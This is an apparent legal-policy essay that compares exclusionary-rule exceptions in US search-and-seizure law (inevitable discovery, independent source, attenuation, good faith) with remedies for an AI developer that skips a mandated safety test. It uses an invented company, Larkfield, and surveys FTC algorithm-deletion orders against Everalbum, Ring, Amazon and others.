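Suppose a warrant takes an officer eight hours of work, the evidence is worth 100 hours of work to him, and there is a 40% chance of finding nothing. Looking inside before applying for the warrant then saves him 3.2 hours on average. Ignoring the risk of a lawsuit or discipline, this is worthwhile if the chance of suppression is below about 5%. In Wilson's Kansas cases, judges disbelieved the police about 9% of the time when they ruled on accusations of lying, excluding the weakest accusations. But a defendant who never learns about the first entry can't challenge it. Because a small difference in the chance of exposure changes whether looking first is worthwhile, neither Scalia nor Marshall was obviously right about the incentives.

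Marshall and Scalia also disagreed about which hypothetical mattered. Marshall asked whether the agents would have returned with a warrant if they had found the warehouse empty. Scalia thought this was irrelevant and asked only whether they would have sought a warrant if they had never gone in. An officer who meant to get a warrant, but looked first to avoid a wasted application, would pass Scalia's test but fail Marshall's. The rule gives that officer a reason to look first, so Marshall's test serves deterrence better.

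### Evidence the police would have found anyway

In *Segura* and *Murray*, the police eventually carried out a lawful search. The Court had gone further a few weeks before *Segura*, in *Nix v. Williams* (1984), when it let in evidence even though the lawful search was never finished. After a ten-year-old girl disappeared in Des Moines, Iowa, police arrested Robert Williams in another city. They promised his lawyer that they wouldn't question him on the drive back. One officer started a conversation anyway, and Williams led them to the girl's body. About 200 volunteers were already searching the area, but the police called off the search when Williams began guiding them.

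The Supreme Court had overturned Williams's first conviction because the conversation violated his right to a lawyer. At his second trial, prosecutors left out what he had said but used the body and its condition as evidence. The Court allowed this, reasoning that if the police may keep evidence that a separate search actually finds, they shouldn't lose it merely because that search stopped early.

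Prosecutors must show that lawful means would more likely than not have led to the discovery, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence". In *Nix*, they could point to searchers who had been approaching the body's location. Justice Brennan accepted the exception in his dissent but wanted the higher standard of "clear and convincing" proof, because the court has to make a finding about something that never happened.

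An appeals court had also required prosecutors to prove that the police had not acted in bad faith. Burger rejected this condition because he reasoned that it would keep juries from seeing evidence the police would have found without any misconduct, and would leave the police worse off than if they had obeyed the law. An officer who breaks the law deliberately can therefore benefit from inevitable discovery as much as one who makes a mistake.

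Burger didn't expect this to encourage misconduct, because an officer will "rarely, if ever" be able to predict whether the evidence would have turned up anyway. His reasoning is persuasive on the facts of *Nix*, since the officer in the car could not have been sure that volunteers would find the body.

It is less persuasive when the lawful discovery would have come from a routine. The UNC School of Government's *The Inevitable Discovery Exception to the Exclusionary Rule* describes a case in which officers illegally searched a home and found a pawn shop receipt for a pistol. A judge admitted the shop's copy of the receipt and the defendant's application to buy the pistol, because officers routinely checked such records in firearms cases. Unlike the search in *Nix*, this check had not begun, so the judge had to predict that it would have happened. Officers also know their own routines, so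 they can often foresee that a court will admit the evidence.

### When the link becomes too weak

Judges sometimes admit evidence that the police would never have found without breaking the law, because so much happened between the illegal act and the discovery. The leading case is *Brown v. Illinois* (1975). Chicago detectives who wanted to question Richard Brown about a murder broke into his apartment and arrested him at gunpoint when he came home. They had neither a warrant nor good grounds. They read him the standard warnings about his right to silence and a lawyer, and within two hours he made an incriminating statement.

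The Illinois courts held that the warnings had broken the link with the illegal arrest. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because police could then arrest anyone illegally and still use what the person said, as long as they read the warnings first. It told judges to consider the warnings together with three other factors: how much time had passed, whether anything significant had happened in between, and especially the purpose and flagrancy of the misconduct. Prosecutors must prove that the link is weak enough. They failed in Brown's case because little time had passed, nothing important had intervened, and the detectives had arrested him in the hope that something would turn up.

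The same factors led to the opposite result in *Utah v. Strieff* (2016). After an anonymous tip about drug dealing, Detective Douglas Fackrell watched a house on and off for about a week. He saw Edward Strieff leave and stopped him without a specific reason to suspect him. Fackrell asked for identification, and a dispatcher told him there was a warrant for Strieff's arrest over a traffic violation. Fackrell arrested him, searched him, and found methamphetamine.

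Only minutes had passed between the illegal stop and the search, which favored suppression. But Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a five-to-three majority, gave more weight to the warrant, which was valid, predated the stop and was unrelated to it. He regarded Fackrell's conduct as at most negligent and saw no sign that the stop was part of a wider pattern.

The dissenters answered that the warrant was hardly a surprise, since Fackrell had stopped Strieff partly to find out who he was, and officers normally check for warrants during a stop. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that government databases listed more than 7.8 million outstanding warrants, most of them apparently for minor offenses. In Ferguson, Missouri, a town of 21,000 people, 16,000 people had warrants against them. Justice Elena Kagan argued that the ruling gave officers more reason to stop people without grounds. An officer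 can't know whether a particular person has a warrant, but where warrants are common, he can expect that if he stops enough people, some will have warrants and the exception will apply to them.

### A valid warrant and a skipped wait

In *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006), Detroit police had a warrant to search Booker Hudson's home for drugs and guns. The Fourth Amendment normally requires officers to knock, announce themselves and give the occupants a reasonable time to answer. These officers announced themselves, waited perhaps three to five seconds, turned the knob of the unlocked door and went in. They found crack cocaine in Hudson's pocket and a loaded gun in the chair where he was sitting. Michigan conceded that the entry was illegal, so the only dispute was about the remedy.

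The Court heard the case twice. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor retired after the first argument, and SCOTUSblog's *Exclusionary rule in trouble?* concludes that the remaining justices were probably split four to four. Her successor, Samuel Alito, joined the five-justice majority that refused to suppress the evidence.

Scalia gave three reasons, any of which might have been enough. The first was causation. Courts exclude evidence only if the police would not have found it without the violation, and even that is not always sufficient. In Hudson's case, he wrote, the officers would have carried out their warrant and found the gun and drugs whether or not they had waited. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who supplied the fifth vote, wrote that if officers skip a 20-second pause and then search lawfully for five hours, their failure to wait can't properly be said to have caused what they found.

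The second reason would apply even if the violation had caused the discovery. Scalia held that a link can also be too weak when suppression wouldn't serve the interest that the broken rule protects. The wait protects people from a violent confrontation with officers they mistake for burglars, saves their door from damage, and lets them get dressed. It has never protected an interest in hiding things from officers who have a warrant to look for them. Someone searched without a warrant, by contrast, is still entitled to keep the government from looking through his papers and belongings, so excluding the evidence protects the interest that the police violated. Davies (2007), in *An Account of Mapp v. Ohio That Misses the Larger Exclusionary Rule Story*, calls this version of attenuation "novel" and warns that it could apply quite broadly.

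Finally, Scalia weighed the harm of excluding the evidence against the deterrence it would provide. Defendants would have a strong reason to dispute how many seconds the police had waited, because winning could mean going free. Officers afraid of losing a case might also wait too long at a dangerous door. He thought exclusion would deter little, because officers had little to gain by skipping the wait. Skipping it could only stop people inside from destroying evidence or resisting, and the law already excuses officers from waiting when they reasonably suspect either. He added that lawsuits and police discipline now deterred such violations, though the dissent disputed this.

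Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent, joined by three others, first attacked the argument about causation, arguing that the officers were in the house only because of their illegal entry. He thought it irrelevant that they would have found the same things if they had entered lawfully. Inevitable discovery covers evidence that would have come to light despite the illegal conduct and independently of it, as the body in *Nix* would have, but not evidence the police would have found only if they had behaved properly. Otherwise, officers who searched without a warrant could use the evidence by showing that a judge would have given them one, which the Court had never allowed.

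The warrant didn't change this, in Breyer's view, because it authorized only a search that complied with the rule. He asked whether a warrant to enter on Tuesday would permit the police to enter on Monday.

Scalia compared the real search with one in which the officers waited a little longer, while Breyer compared it with one in which the illegal entry never happened. Courts often make Scalia's kind of comparison in accident cases. To decide whether speeding caused a crash, they ask whether the car would have crashed at a lawful speed. But taken alone, this comparison would also excuse nearly any warrantless search made on good grounds, since the officers could have obtained a warrant. Scalia's second reason prevents that result, because a search without a warrant violates the interest that suppression protects. *Hudson* therefore depends more on the purpose of the wait than on causation.

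Breyer thought courts should not examine the purpose of each rule so closely. He argued that a failure to announce makes the whole search unreasonable, and that courts exclude what an unreasonable search produces. They don't normally ask whether the evidence relates to the reason the search was illegal. In other cases, courts have excluded drugs even though nobody had a right to possess them.

His strongest argument concerns incentives. The police in *Segura* could not safely have counted on a court accepting their warrant as an independent source, and the officer in *Nix* could not have counted on the volunteers. But officers carrying a valid warrant "will almost always know" before they reach the door that they can skip the wait without having what they find suppressed.

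Scalia answered that officers gain almost nothing by skipping the wait. Breyer pointed to reports that some drug officers believe their safety depends on a fast entry with overwhelming force. If so, they have a strong motive to skip the wait, but one unrelated to obtaining evidence they couldn't find lawfully. Suppression would then not work in the way Stuntz admired, because officers would gain surprise but lose the gun and drugs. That supports Scalia's complaint that the remedy is disproportionate, but it doesn't show that officers would obey the rule without the remedy.

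Breyer also argued that the drawbacks Scalia listed were those of the exclusionary rule in general, and that a concern about dangerous entries was really an objection to requiring police to wait. Because the police had a warrant to look for guns, Breyer thought the prosecutor could probably have justified a quick entry if he had tried. A FindLaw column similarly criticizes the Court for weighing the rule's drawbacks across all cases against its benefits in a single kind of case, which nearly always makes a new exception look worthwhile.

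### Honest mistakes

Under the good-faith exceptions, courts can admit evidence even when it came directly from the illegal search. The reasoning is that suppression can't deter an officer who reasonably believes he is obeying the law. In *Leon*, the Court applied this reasoning to officers who relied on a defective warrant. It then extended it to officers who relied on a statute that judges later struck down or on a court clerk's mistaken records.

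In all these cases, someone outside the police had made the mistake. *Herring v. United States* (2009) extended the exception to a mistake by the police themselves. An Alabama officer arrested Bennie Herring on a warrant that a neighboring county's computer still listed, although a court had recalled it five months earlier. The officer found drugs and a pistol, and the Court voted five to four not to suppress them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that exclusion is meant for deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, and in some circumstances for recurring or systemic negligence. A single careless record-keeping error did not qualify. The Court supported this by describing how blatantly the officers in *Weeks* had broken the law (Clancy, 2013, *The Fourth Amendment's Exclusionary Rule as a Constitutional Right*).

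Suppressing evidence could reduce even errors that an officer doesn't know he is making, because it gives his superiors a reason to train him better or check their records more often. *Culpability, Deterrence, and the Exclusionary Rule* (Kinports 2013) compares suppression after a reasonable mistake with strict liability, under which people pay for harm even if they were careful and so have a reason to take extra precautions. The majority in *Leon* acknowledged this possible effect but dismissed it as speculative. Kinports examined three theories of deterrence, covering individual self-interest, the behavior of organizations, and the message that punishment sends, and concluded that none of them clearly supports exempting negligent violations from suppression.

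### Did the police change what they did?

The justices argued about incentives mostly from examples. *Murray* is weak evidence that police search first and seek a warrant afterwards. The trial judge found that the agents had forced the door to catch anyone still inside and to prevent the destruction of evidence, and Scalia saw nothing to suggest that they went in merely to check whether a warrant was worth getting. The government's brief in *Segura* gives a small example on the other side. After the agents occupied the apartment, the local US Attorney circulated a memorandum telling staff to seek warrants whenever possible, at any hour. But the memorandum came before the Supreme Court ruled, so it can't show how anyone responded to the exception.

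In *Hudson*, Breyer called reported violations of the duty to knock and wait "legion" and saw signs of a widespread pattern, while Kennedy wrote that nobody had demonstrated one. The cases Breyer cited don't give a rate of violations, because they leave out how many entries the police made lawfully. They also all came before the decision, so they can't show whether officers knocked less often afterwards.

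The clearest example of police exploiting an exception comes from interrogations. In 1985, the Supreme Court ruled that a confession taken without the required warnings does not automatically make a second one, taken after the warnings, inadmissible. In *Missouri v. Seibert* (2004), an officer admitted that he had deliberately withheld the warnings until a suspect confessed, then read them to her and had her repeat the confession. He had learned the technique in training, and a national police training organization promoted it. The Court excluded the second confession. The case shows that police instructors study exceptions and teach officers how to use them, which makes Marshall's prediction in *Murray* more believable. However, it is only one case about a different rule, and it doesn't show how often officers used the method.

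Craig Uchida and colleagues tested the effects of the good-faith exception more systematically. They collected search warrant applications in seven jurisdictions from three-month periods before and after *Leon*, and reported in 1988 that the decision had made little difference. This counts against the fear that officers would quickly become careless once courts stopped penalizing defective warrants. But police can take years to adapt to a ruling, as Canon argued about *Mapp*, and warrant applications don't cover searches that officers made without a warrant.

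Warrant applications would be an especially poor way to detect the searches that Marshall feared, since officers would either not apply or apply without mentioning the first entry. To find out how often these searches happen, researchers would need observers who were with the officers before the application, or something like location records from police cars.

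## How an AI developer could argue that it would have got there anyway

A developer that skipped a safety test could defend its model much as prosecutors defended the evidence in *Nix* and *Hudson*. It would argue that it could have obtained the same model lawfully, so taking the model away would leave it worse off than if it had obeyed the law. Whether this is a good argument depends on what would have happened if the developer had run the test.

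### What skipping a test causes

Skipping a test usually doesn't make a model more capable, so a developer whose model would have passed gains mainly time. If the testers would have found a fixable problem, following the law would have left the developer with the same model plus safeguards, which might have made it less useful to some customers. The developer would have ended up with no model only if the problem couldn't be fixed.

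Deletion is therefore a suitable way to take back the gain only if the test would have stopped the developer's project. It has a similar weakness when the wrong is unlawful data, because the model could be compared with one trained without the disputed data, which might be nearly as good, rather than with no model at all. Frazier and Lee (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss alternatives to deletion that suit this comparison better, including unlearning, fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) and training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular data influenced a model.

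If the model would have passed its test, the developer looks much like the police in *Hudson*, who entered a few seconds early and found evidence they would have found anyway.

But the Detroit officers already had a warrant, and waiting longer at the door couldn't have changed the judge's decision. An AI system can fail a safety test, so the test is more like applying for a warrant, which a judge can refuse. Courts don't excuse officers who search without a warrant just because a judge would probably have issued one.

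The U.S. Supreme Court's other reasons in *Hudson* also help a developer less than they helped the police. Withdrawing an untested model serves the test's purpose of protecting the public, and a developer may gain weeks of sales by skipping the test. The Court also contrasted disputes over how long police should have waited before entering with the warrant requirement, where "either there was or was not a warrant". A regulator can usually tell just as easily whether a developer ran a test.

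Nobody knows what a skipped test would have found, and the developer is to blame for that. Just as prosecutors must prove inevitable discovery, the developer should have to prove that its model would have passed.

### A developer that skips the test

Suppose a law bans developers from releasing a new AI model, or using it in their own research, until outside experts check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The check takes eight weeks and costs $2 million. Larkfield, an invented company, finishes training a model called L1 in early January and releases it immediately without the check.

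At this point, Larkfield has lawfully obtained everything it holds. It has L1's weights, the code that trained the model, and a data recipe, which lists the sources of training data and how much of each to use. It also has the results of dozens of smaller experiments and employees who remember which ideas failed.

After the release, Larkfield starts to collect things it had no right to yet, including revenue, customers' conversations with L1, reports of L1's mistakes, and L1's answers, which the company saves as training data. In June, it begins training a smaller and cheaper model, L2, partly on those answers. In September, a former employee tells the regulator about the missing check.

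### Testing late and passing

In October, Larkfield hires the experts, and L1 passes its check. The company argues that L1 is now as lawful as a model that was checked on time. The closest police case is *Murray*, in which the agents got their warrant only after breaking into the warehouse.

The result makes it less likely that L1 is dangerous and suggests that L1 would have passed in January too. If so, Larkfield gained eight weeks rather than a model it could never have sold. But the company may have changed L1 since January, and nine months of error reports from customers may have helped it fix the weakness that the experts would have found. The experts therefore need to test the January version, which they can do only if Larkfield kept a copy.

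One reply is that Larkfield had already broken the law when it released L1, and nothing it did later could change that. Utsunomiya and colleagues make this argument about copyright, comparing a developer that copies books unlawfully and later deletes them to a thief who returns stolen property. The thief may get a lighter punishment but has still committed theft. The argument is correct, but it doesn't follow that Larkfield should lose L1.

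The objection about incentives is stronger. If passing the checks late excused everything, and Larkfield had a one-in-five chance of getting caught, it would expect to spend $400,000 on checks instead of $2 million, and would also gain eight weeks of sales. Larkfield should therefore lose less if it passes late, but it should still lose something.

### Rivals with the same ability

At a hearing in November, Larkfield shows that two competitors released equally capable models in April and May, after proper checks. It uses a version of the inevitable discovery argument, claiming that the capability would have been developed anyway.

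This argument has some force on safety, since deleting L1 won't keep the ability from the public, but it is weak on deterrence. In *Nix*, prosecutors had to show that a search already under way would have found the body. A competitor's success shows that an ability was within reach, but not that Larkfield would have reached it lawfully, or when. The competitors also probably lost sales to Larkfield while they waited for the results of the check it skipped. If they had skipped the check too, each company could have defended itself by pointing to the others. And if one of them had trained its model on L1's answers, the ability would have spread partly because of Larkfield's violation.

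Courts partly accept this kind of argument in trade-secret cases. The Ninth Circuit's *Winston Research Corporation v. Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company* (1965) concerned a tape recorder that kept its tape moving at an unusually steady speed. Mincom, a division of the company now called 3M, had spent four years developing it. The head of the project then left to found Winston Research with Mincom's former sales manager. They hired many of the technicians who had worked on the machine and built an equally accurate one in about fourteen months.

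Mincom and Winston had both removed the heavy flywheel used in earlier machines so that the motor could correct its speed faster. An expert testified that any technician in the field would have taken this approach if asked to build such a machine. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, therefore left Winston free to use it. But the court protected the detailed specifications, which Mincom had found only through long trial and error. In Larkfield's case, the competitors' success could help to show how long lawful development takes. That would help to estimate how much time Larkfield saved by skipping the check, but it wouldn't prove that Larkfield saved none.

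### Retraining after the order

In December, the regulator orders Larkfield to delete L1. Destroying the weights removes only part of what the company has.

| What Larkfield holds | When it obtained it | Does deleting L1 remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| L1's weights | Before the violation | Yes |
| Code and data recipe | Before the violation | No |
| Results of training experiments | Mostly before | No |
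| Customers' conversations and error reports | During the violation | Only if the order covers them |
| L1's saved answers, and L2 | During the violation | Only if the order covers them |
| Staff knowledge | Before and during | No |

By March, Larkfield has used the original code and data to train a replacement, L3. This time it pays for the check and waits for the result before releasing the model.

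Larkfield can argue that L3 has an independent source, and the argument is strong in this case because the company's data and code were lawful from the beginning and L3 has passed the check that L1 lacked. The order has forced Larkfield to pay for rebuilding and to go several months without its main product, but it can't keep the company from selling a model with the same abilities.

The best reply is that the illegal release may have contributed to L3. If Larkfield used its customers' conversations or error reports to improve L3, it benefited from information it should not have had so early. The *Murray* test adapts fairly well to this case. Larkfield would have to show that what it learned from the release neither prompted it to train L3 nor went into the training.

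The reply is stronger if the law requires permission before training, because the training run is then illegal and whatever the developer learns from it is illegally obtained. Suppose Larkfield tried five data recipes at $40 million each, and only the fifth worked. Even after deleting L1's weights, it would know which recipe to use and could build L3 for $40 million instead of $200 million, so it would keep knowledge worth $160 million.

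Lemley (2017), in *The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law*, calls knowledge of what doesn't work "negative know-how" and says trade-secret law protects it. But courts have trouble stopping people from using it. The original order against Winston banned its staff from using their knowledge of "what not to do" in building the recorder. The Ninth Circuit struck out that part because the employees had a right to use their general skill and experience. A regulator would probably face the same limit. It can order Larkfield to destroy its experimental results, but it can't reasonably forbid engineers to remember them.

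### A successor trained on the old model's outputs

Larkfield also wants to keep L2, the cheaper model it trained partly on L1's answers. It points out that L2 has its own weights and has passed its own check. In *Silverthorne*, Holmes rejected a similar argument about copied papers.

If regulators accepted the argument, distillation would make deletion almost useless. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a rule for copyright cases that would cover L2. Courts would presume that a model is tainted if its developer "principally derived" it from an unlawful one. This would include distilling the unlawful model, starting from its weights, merging it with another model, or using its outputs for a substantial part of the training data.

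Larkfield has a better argument, based on timing. It began training L2 in June. If it had ordered the check in January and L1 had passed, it could have used L1's answers lawfully from early March, and the violation would have made no difference to L2. Scalia's reasoning about causation in *Hudson* would favor Larkfield, but Breyer's would not, because L2 still came from a model that Larkfield had no right to use at the time.

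Breyer's approach deters better because Larkfield didn't know in June whether L1 would pass. Scalia's approach takes away less from a developer that can prove its model would have passed. If L1 would have failed, or if nobody can tell, Larkfield has no good argument for keeping L2. Much also depends on what the law forbids. If the law had restricted only the release of L1, Larkfield could lawfully have trained L2 internally without any check.

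### When later training weakens the link

By the following summer, L2 is still on sale while Larkfield appeals. L2 was first trained on 2 trillion tokens, of which 600 billion, or 30%, were L1's answers. Larkfield has since trained it on another 8 trillion tokens from newly licensed sources, which reduces L1's share to 6%. The company now makes the attenuation argument, which is that the link to L1 has become too weak to matter.

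It may be true, because further training can change a model a great deal. But the share of tokens is a poor measure of how much L2 still depends on L1. If L2 learned to write software from L1's answers, trillions of tokens on other subjects might leave that ability mostly intact. Mukherjee and Chang would therefore have courts consider both the size and the importance of L1's contribution. Comparing two small models, one trained with L1's answers and one without, would be a more direct check. But training them costs money, and results from small models don't always hold for large ones.

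The factors from *Brown* mostly count against Larkfield too. Time has passed, but Larkfield broke the law knowingly, and the intervening event was its own decision to keep training. In *Strieff*, by contrast, the intervening event was the discovery of an arrest warrant that predated the illegal stop and was unrelated to it. If a developer could weaken the link to its violation by training further, it would have a reason to train as fast as possible once it heard about an investigation.

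### Weighing what the developer added

Intellectual property lawyers have faced these problems for decades, and Lemley finds that they have solved them inconsistently. In one trade-secret case, a company learned another company's secrets while negotiating to buy it, then used them partly to make sure its own product was different. The court still held the would-be buyer liable. Copyright law, by contrast, generally doesn't restrict a final product that doesn't itself infringe, even if its maker copied unlawfully while developing it.

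Lemley proposes that courts consider three things before they take away a product that is lawful in itself but began with a violation:

- how much valuable work the defendant added
- whether the defendant broke the law deliberately
- how hard such violations are to detect, though he is less sure how much this should count

He includes deliberateness because a penalty can lead someone who would choose to infringe to buy a license instead, but it can't easily deter accidental infringement without also discouraging legitimate business. For an AI developer, running the test is the equivalent of buying the license.

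Larkfield acted deliberately, and only a former employee's report exposed it. Both facts favor a severe remedy. But all of L1's abilities came from Larkfield's own lawful work, which weighs heavily against destroying the model. Lemley warns against shutting down valuable products, such as drugs or computer programs, because of how they were made. His test would therefore probably lead to a payment or a temporary ban, unless L1 turned out to be dangerous.

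Mukherjee and Chang think the test is unworkable for AI models that learn from other models. Decisions are spread across many people and automated processes, so it is hard to say what anyone intended, and it is also hard to work out how much each earlier model contributed. Their point about contribution is persuasive. Kaminski similarly worries in her Jotwell review that, under Wilf-Townsend's proposal, estimating how much of a model's value came from the wrongdoing could bring back the valuation problems that deletion avoids. But intention is easier to establish for the test Larkfield skipped, because someone there decided to release L1 without it.

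Honest developers would lose little under Lemley's test, since a company that misunderstood a vague rule would probably keep its model. Their main burden would be uncertainty, because nobody can predict how a court will balance three such different considerations. The regulator would need records of who knew about the duty, who approved the release, and what they expected testing to show. Developers might respond by writing less down, but that would be harder if a named executive had to sign a statement before each release.

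### Presuming that derived models are tainted

Under Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, a court first has to find that a developer trained the original model unlawfully. The claimant then has to produce evidence that a later model principally derives from it. If the claimant does, the developer has to prove either that it has removed the taint or that the later model has a clean lineage, meaning an independent and lawful training history. The developer can remove the taint by rebuilding the model from clean data or by unlearning that independent auditors have verified.

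They put the burden of proof on the developer because it holds the evidence. US patent law does something similar when a patent owner can't see whether a manufacturer used the patented process. Once the owner has made an initial case, the manufacturer has to prove that it used a different process.

The paper compares its two defenses to the independent source and attenuation doctrines. It offers no equivalent of inevitable discovery, so a developer couldn't rebut the presumption merely by saying that it would have developed the capability anyway. This helps deterrence, because that argument is the easiest to make up afterwards.

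A safety regulator could adapt the rule by starting from a finding that the developer skipped a required test. Larkfield could then keep L3 if it had trained the model without information from the illegal release. It would have to discard L2 unless it rebuilt the model or successfully removed L1's influence. Utsunomiya and colleagues' objection to unlearning seems too strict for a skipped safety test if L2 retains nothing from L1's answers, although Larkfield should still lose any time it saved.

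The rule needs far more records than Lemley's test. Mukherjee and Chang want developers to keep lists of all their training data, with digital fingerprints that would reveal later changes. They also want licenses, the code needed to repeat the training, and a chart showing which earlier version each model came from. If these documents didn't settle the matter, a neutral expert could examine the model confidentially and report only the conclusions.

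An honest developer that keeps such records can defend itself quickly, but one that has lost them could be forced to discard a model it built lawfully. Small companies would find the paperwork hardest. Mukherjee and Chang reply that standard certified datasets should reduce the burden, and that repairing one part of a model can cost less than rebuilding it. They also argue that the current uncertainty, in which one lawsuit can threaten a whole company, may discourage small developers more than a strict but clear rule would. This is plausible, but they don't estimate the costs.

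The presumption could also hurt innocent customers. Suppose a start-up paid for access to L1 and trained its own product on its answers, without knowing about the missing check. According to Jotwell, Lee criticizes deletion in general for this reason, because many businesses may build on one model. Mukherjee and Chang would let courts treat innocent users more leniently. A regulator could instead apply the presumption only to the developer that broke the law, but Larkfield might then have a friendly company train the successor.

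### Separated development teams

Software companies sometimes use a "clean room" to show that they haven't copied a competitor. Engineers who have never seen the competitor's code write the new product, so similarities can't come from copying. Mukherjee and Chang treat proof of a clean lineage as the equivalent for AI.

Larkfield could have L3 built by people with no access to L1, its saved answers or its customers' conversations. They would also have to write their code without L1's help. The company would need to keep logs of who opened which files, records of who worked on which team, and messages between the teams. Even then, a manager who knew which recipe had worked for L1 could steer the new team toward it by approving one budget and refusing another.

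A second team would be a heavy burden for Larkfield, because it would have to keep its most experienced people away from its most important project. A small company might not have enough specialists for two teams. Developers that run their tests on time would rarely need a second team, though some might set one up to protect themselves against a false accusation.

Separating teams also does little good when a developer has only skipped a test before release. Larkfield's code and data recipe were lawful, so it makes no sense to hide them from the people who build L3. It would be enough to keep those people from using what the company gained from the illegal release. Separation is more useful when a developer trained a model without the permission it needed, because the results of the training run were then also gained unlawfully.

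### Taking back the time

A head-start injunction fits a skipped test better, because skipping a test mainly gains the developer time. In Lemley's example, Anne needs two years to turn a secret idea into a product, which will reveal the secret when it goes on sale. Benjamin steals the idea after one year, so he can reach the market a year earlier than if he had waited for Anne's product. A court would then bar him from selling his version for a year.

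Mincom argued that a two-year ban was too short because it had needed four years to develop its recorder and Winston had needed only fourteen months. It wanted at least three years, counted from the end of the appeals. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because Mincom had begun selling the recorder, and anyone who bought one could now study it. In the court's view, the ban should last as long as a lawful competitor would need to build a matching machine after the secret became public. It thought Winston's fourteen months was a fair measure of that time.

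The appeals court nonetheless upheld the two-year ban. The trial judge had presumably lengthened it because outsiders would need time to work out how the recorder was built, and because Winston had delayed Mincom by hiring away its key staff. The courts also let interested government agencies keep access to Winston's machine. An order against an AI developer could make similar exceptions for hospitals or other users who can't quickly switch to another model.

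Other courts have used the same approach. In *K-2 Ski Company v. Head Ski Co Inc* (1974), a ski maker had used two of a competitor's manufacturing secrets. The court banned it from using one for two years and the other for one year, based on how long lawful development would have taken. Lemley also cites a 2008 case in which a court set the period at five months. A regulator could similarly set a separate period for each test that a developer skipped.

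The starting point is simple for Larkfield because the check takes eight weeks. But an eight-week ban in December would cost Larkfield less than it gained from the extra eight weeks in January. Suppose L1 earned $10 million a week when it was new, and its weekly revenue halved every six months. By skipping the check, Larkfield gained its first eight weeks of sales, worth about $72 million. Eleven months later, L1 earns just under $3 million a week, so an eight-week ban costs only about $20 million.

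The regulator would have to keep L1 off the market for about 43 weeks to take back the full $72 million through a ban alone. Or it could impose the eight-week ban and order Larkfield to pay the remaining $52 million. Trade-secret courts do something similar when a product is already on sale, letting the defendant continue but making it pay a royalty. Even if an order took the whole $72 million, Larkfield could expect to keep about $58 million if it had a one-in-five chance of getting caught. A head-start injunction therefore needs an extra penalty to deter.

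This remedy is the easiest on honest developers, because a company that skips a step by mistake loses about what it gained and keeps its model. Customers lose the product only for a while. The regulator also needs only simple records of when training finished, when the developer released the model, how long the check normally takes, and what the model earned each week. Testing organizations could confirm how long other developers waited, so the regulator wouldn't have to rely entirely on Larkfield.

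The calculation works only if L1 would have passed. If the January version fails its late test, Larkfield had no right to sell it at all, so the eight-week figure does not apply. The ban should then last until the company has fixed the problem and passed a new check, and everything it earned in the meantime counts as gain.

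## Whether courts and regulators would order deletion and could check it

In the example, Larkfield had to delete L1 only because a regulator was willing to order it. Since the Cambridge Analytica order, the FTC has obtained deletion orders against at least nine real companies. Most of these companies had already stopped using the models or could easily do without them. When deletion would have harmed a leading product, Amazon's Alexa, the FTC let Amazon keep its existing models.

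### What companies have had to delete

Everalbum used its face recognition software in its photo-storage app, Ever, and also sold it to businesses. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required the company to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts, along with the models it had developed from users' pictures. Everalbum had ninety days to destroy the models, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

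The company, which had renamed itself Paravision, hardly needed the models by the time it was ordered to delete them. It had closed its unprofitable app, Ever, in August 2020, and in September it released a new face recognition model that it said used no data from Ever's users. The FTC announced the proposed settlement in January 2021. A company representative quoted in Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption* said the order reflected "a change that has already taken place".

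In *Why we are closing the Ever photo storage service*, Paravision had attributed the accuracy of its software to its skill in deep learning and told customers to expect the same performance without the photos. It had good reason to say so, because it was giving up the data. But if the claim was roughly right, the order made Paravision destroy models it had already replaced. Paravision may also have used the old models to help build the new one, and its statement about users' data doesn't rule this out.

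The next order may have destroyed nothing. In 2022, the FTC settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over an app that collected children's data without their parents' permission. The companies had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) that the FTC had not alleged that the companies trained any algorithms on the data, and had identified none to destroy. The firm thought deletion might become a standard penalty even in cases that had little to do with algorithms.

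In May 2023, the FTC brought cases against two Amazon businesses on the same day and treated their models differently. According to its announcement, the FTC required Ring, which makes home security cameras, to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that the company had unlawfully reviewed. Wilf-Townsend notes that the order made an exception where deletion was technically infeasible.

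The other case concerned children's voice recordings from Alexa devices. Amazon had to delete certain recordings, location data and inactive child accounts, and could not use that data to train future algorithms (WilmerHale, *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon’s Alexa and Ring Divisions*, 2023). But Amazon kept the models it had already trained on the recordings.

The FTC had alleged that Amazon discovered several times over several years that it was failing to delete location data when customers asked, and failed each time to fix the problem. Wilf-Townsend thinks that repeated, knowing violations like these can justify deleting a model even when its value greatly exceeds the unlawful gain. There may have been a good reason to spare Alexa, since the children's recordings probably accounted for only part of what its models could do. Still, other developers could reasonably conclude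 that an important product is safer from deletion than a minor one.

| Company and year of order | Models or products it had to destroy | How much it depended on them |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Face recognition models trained on users' photos | Little, because it had released a replacement |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Any algorithms built from children's data | Probably not at all, because nobody had identified any |
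| Ring, 2023 | Models derived from unlawfully reviewed videos | Probably only partly, because it mainly sold cameras |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Models built from schoolchildren's data | Little, because it had closed its US service |
| Amazon (Alexa), 2023 | No existing models | Heavily, but it kept them |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Models derived from images of customers | Little, because it had stopped using the system in 2020 |
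| Avast, 2024 | Models and software based on browsing data | Little, because it had closed the subsidiary that sold the data |
| X-Mode, 2024; Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, 2025 | Models and other products derived from location data | Heavily, because selling such data was their business |

The location-data companies had the most to lose, because their business was selling information about where people's phones had been. But X-Mode could keep its old data and products if it obtained people's consent or removed the sensitive details.

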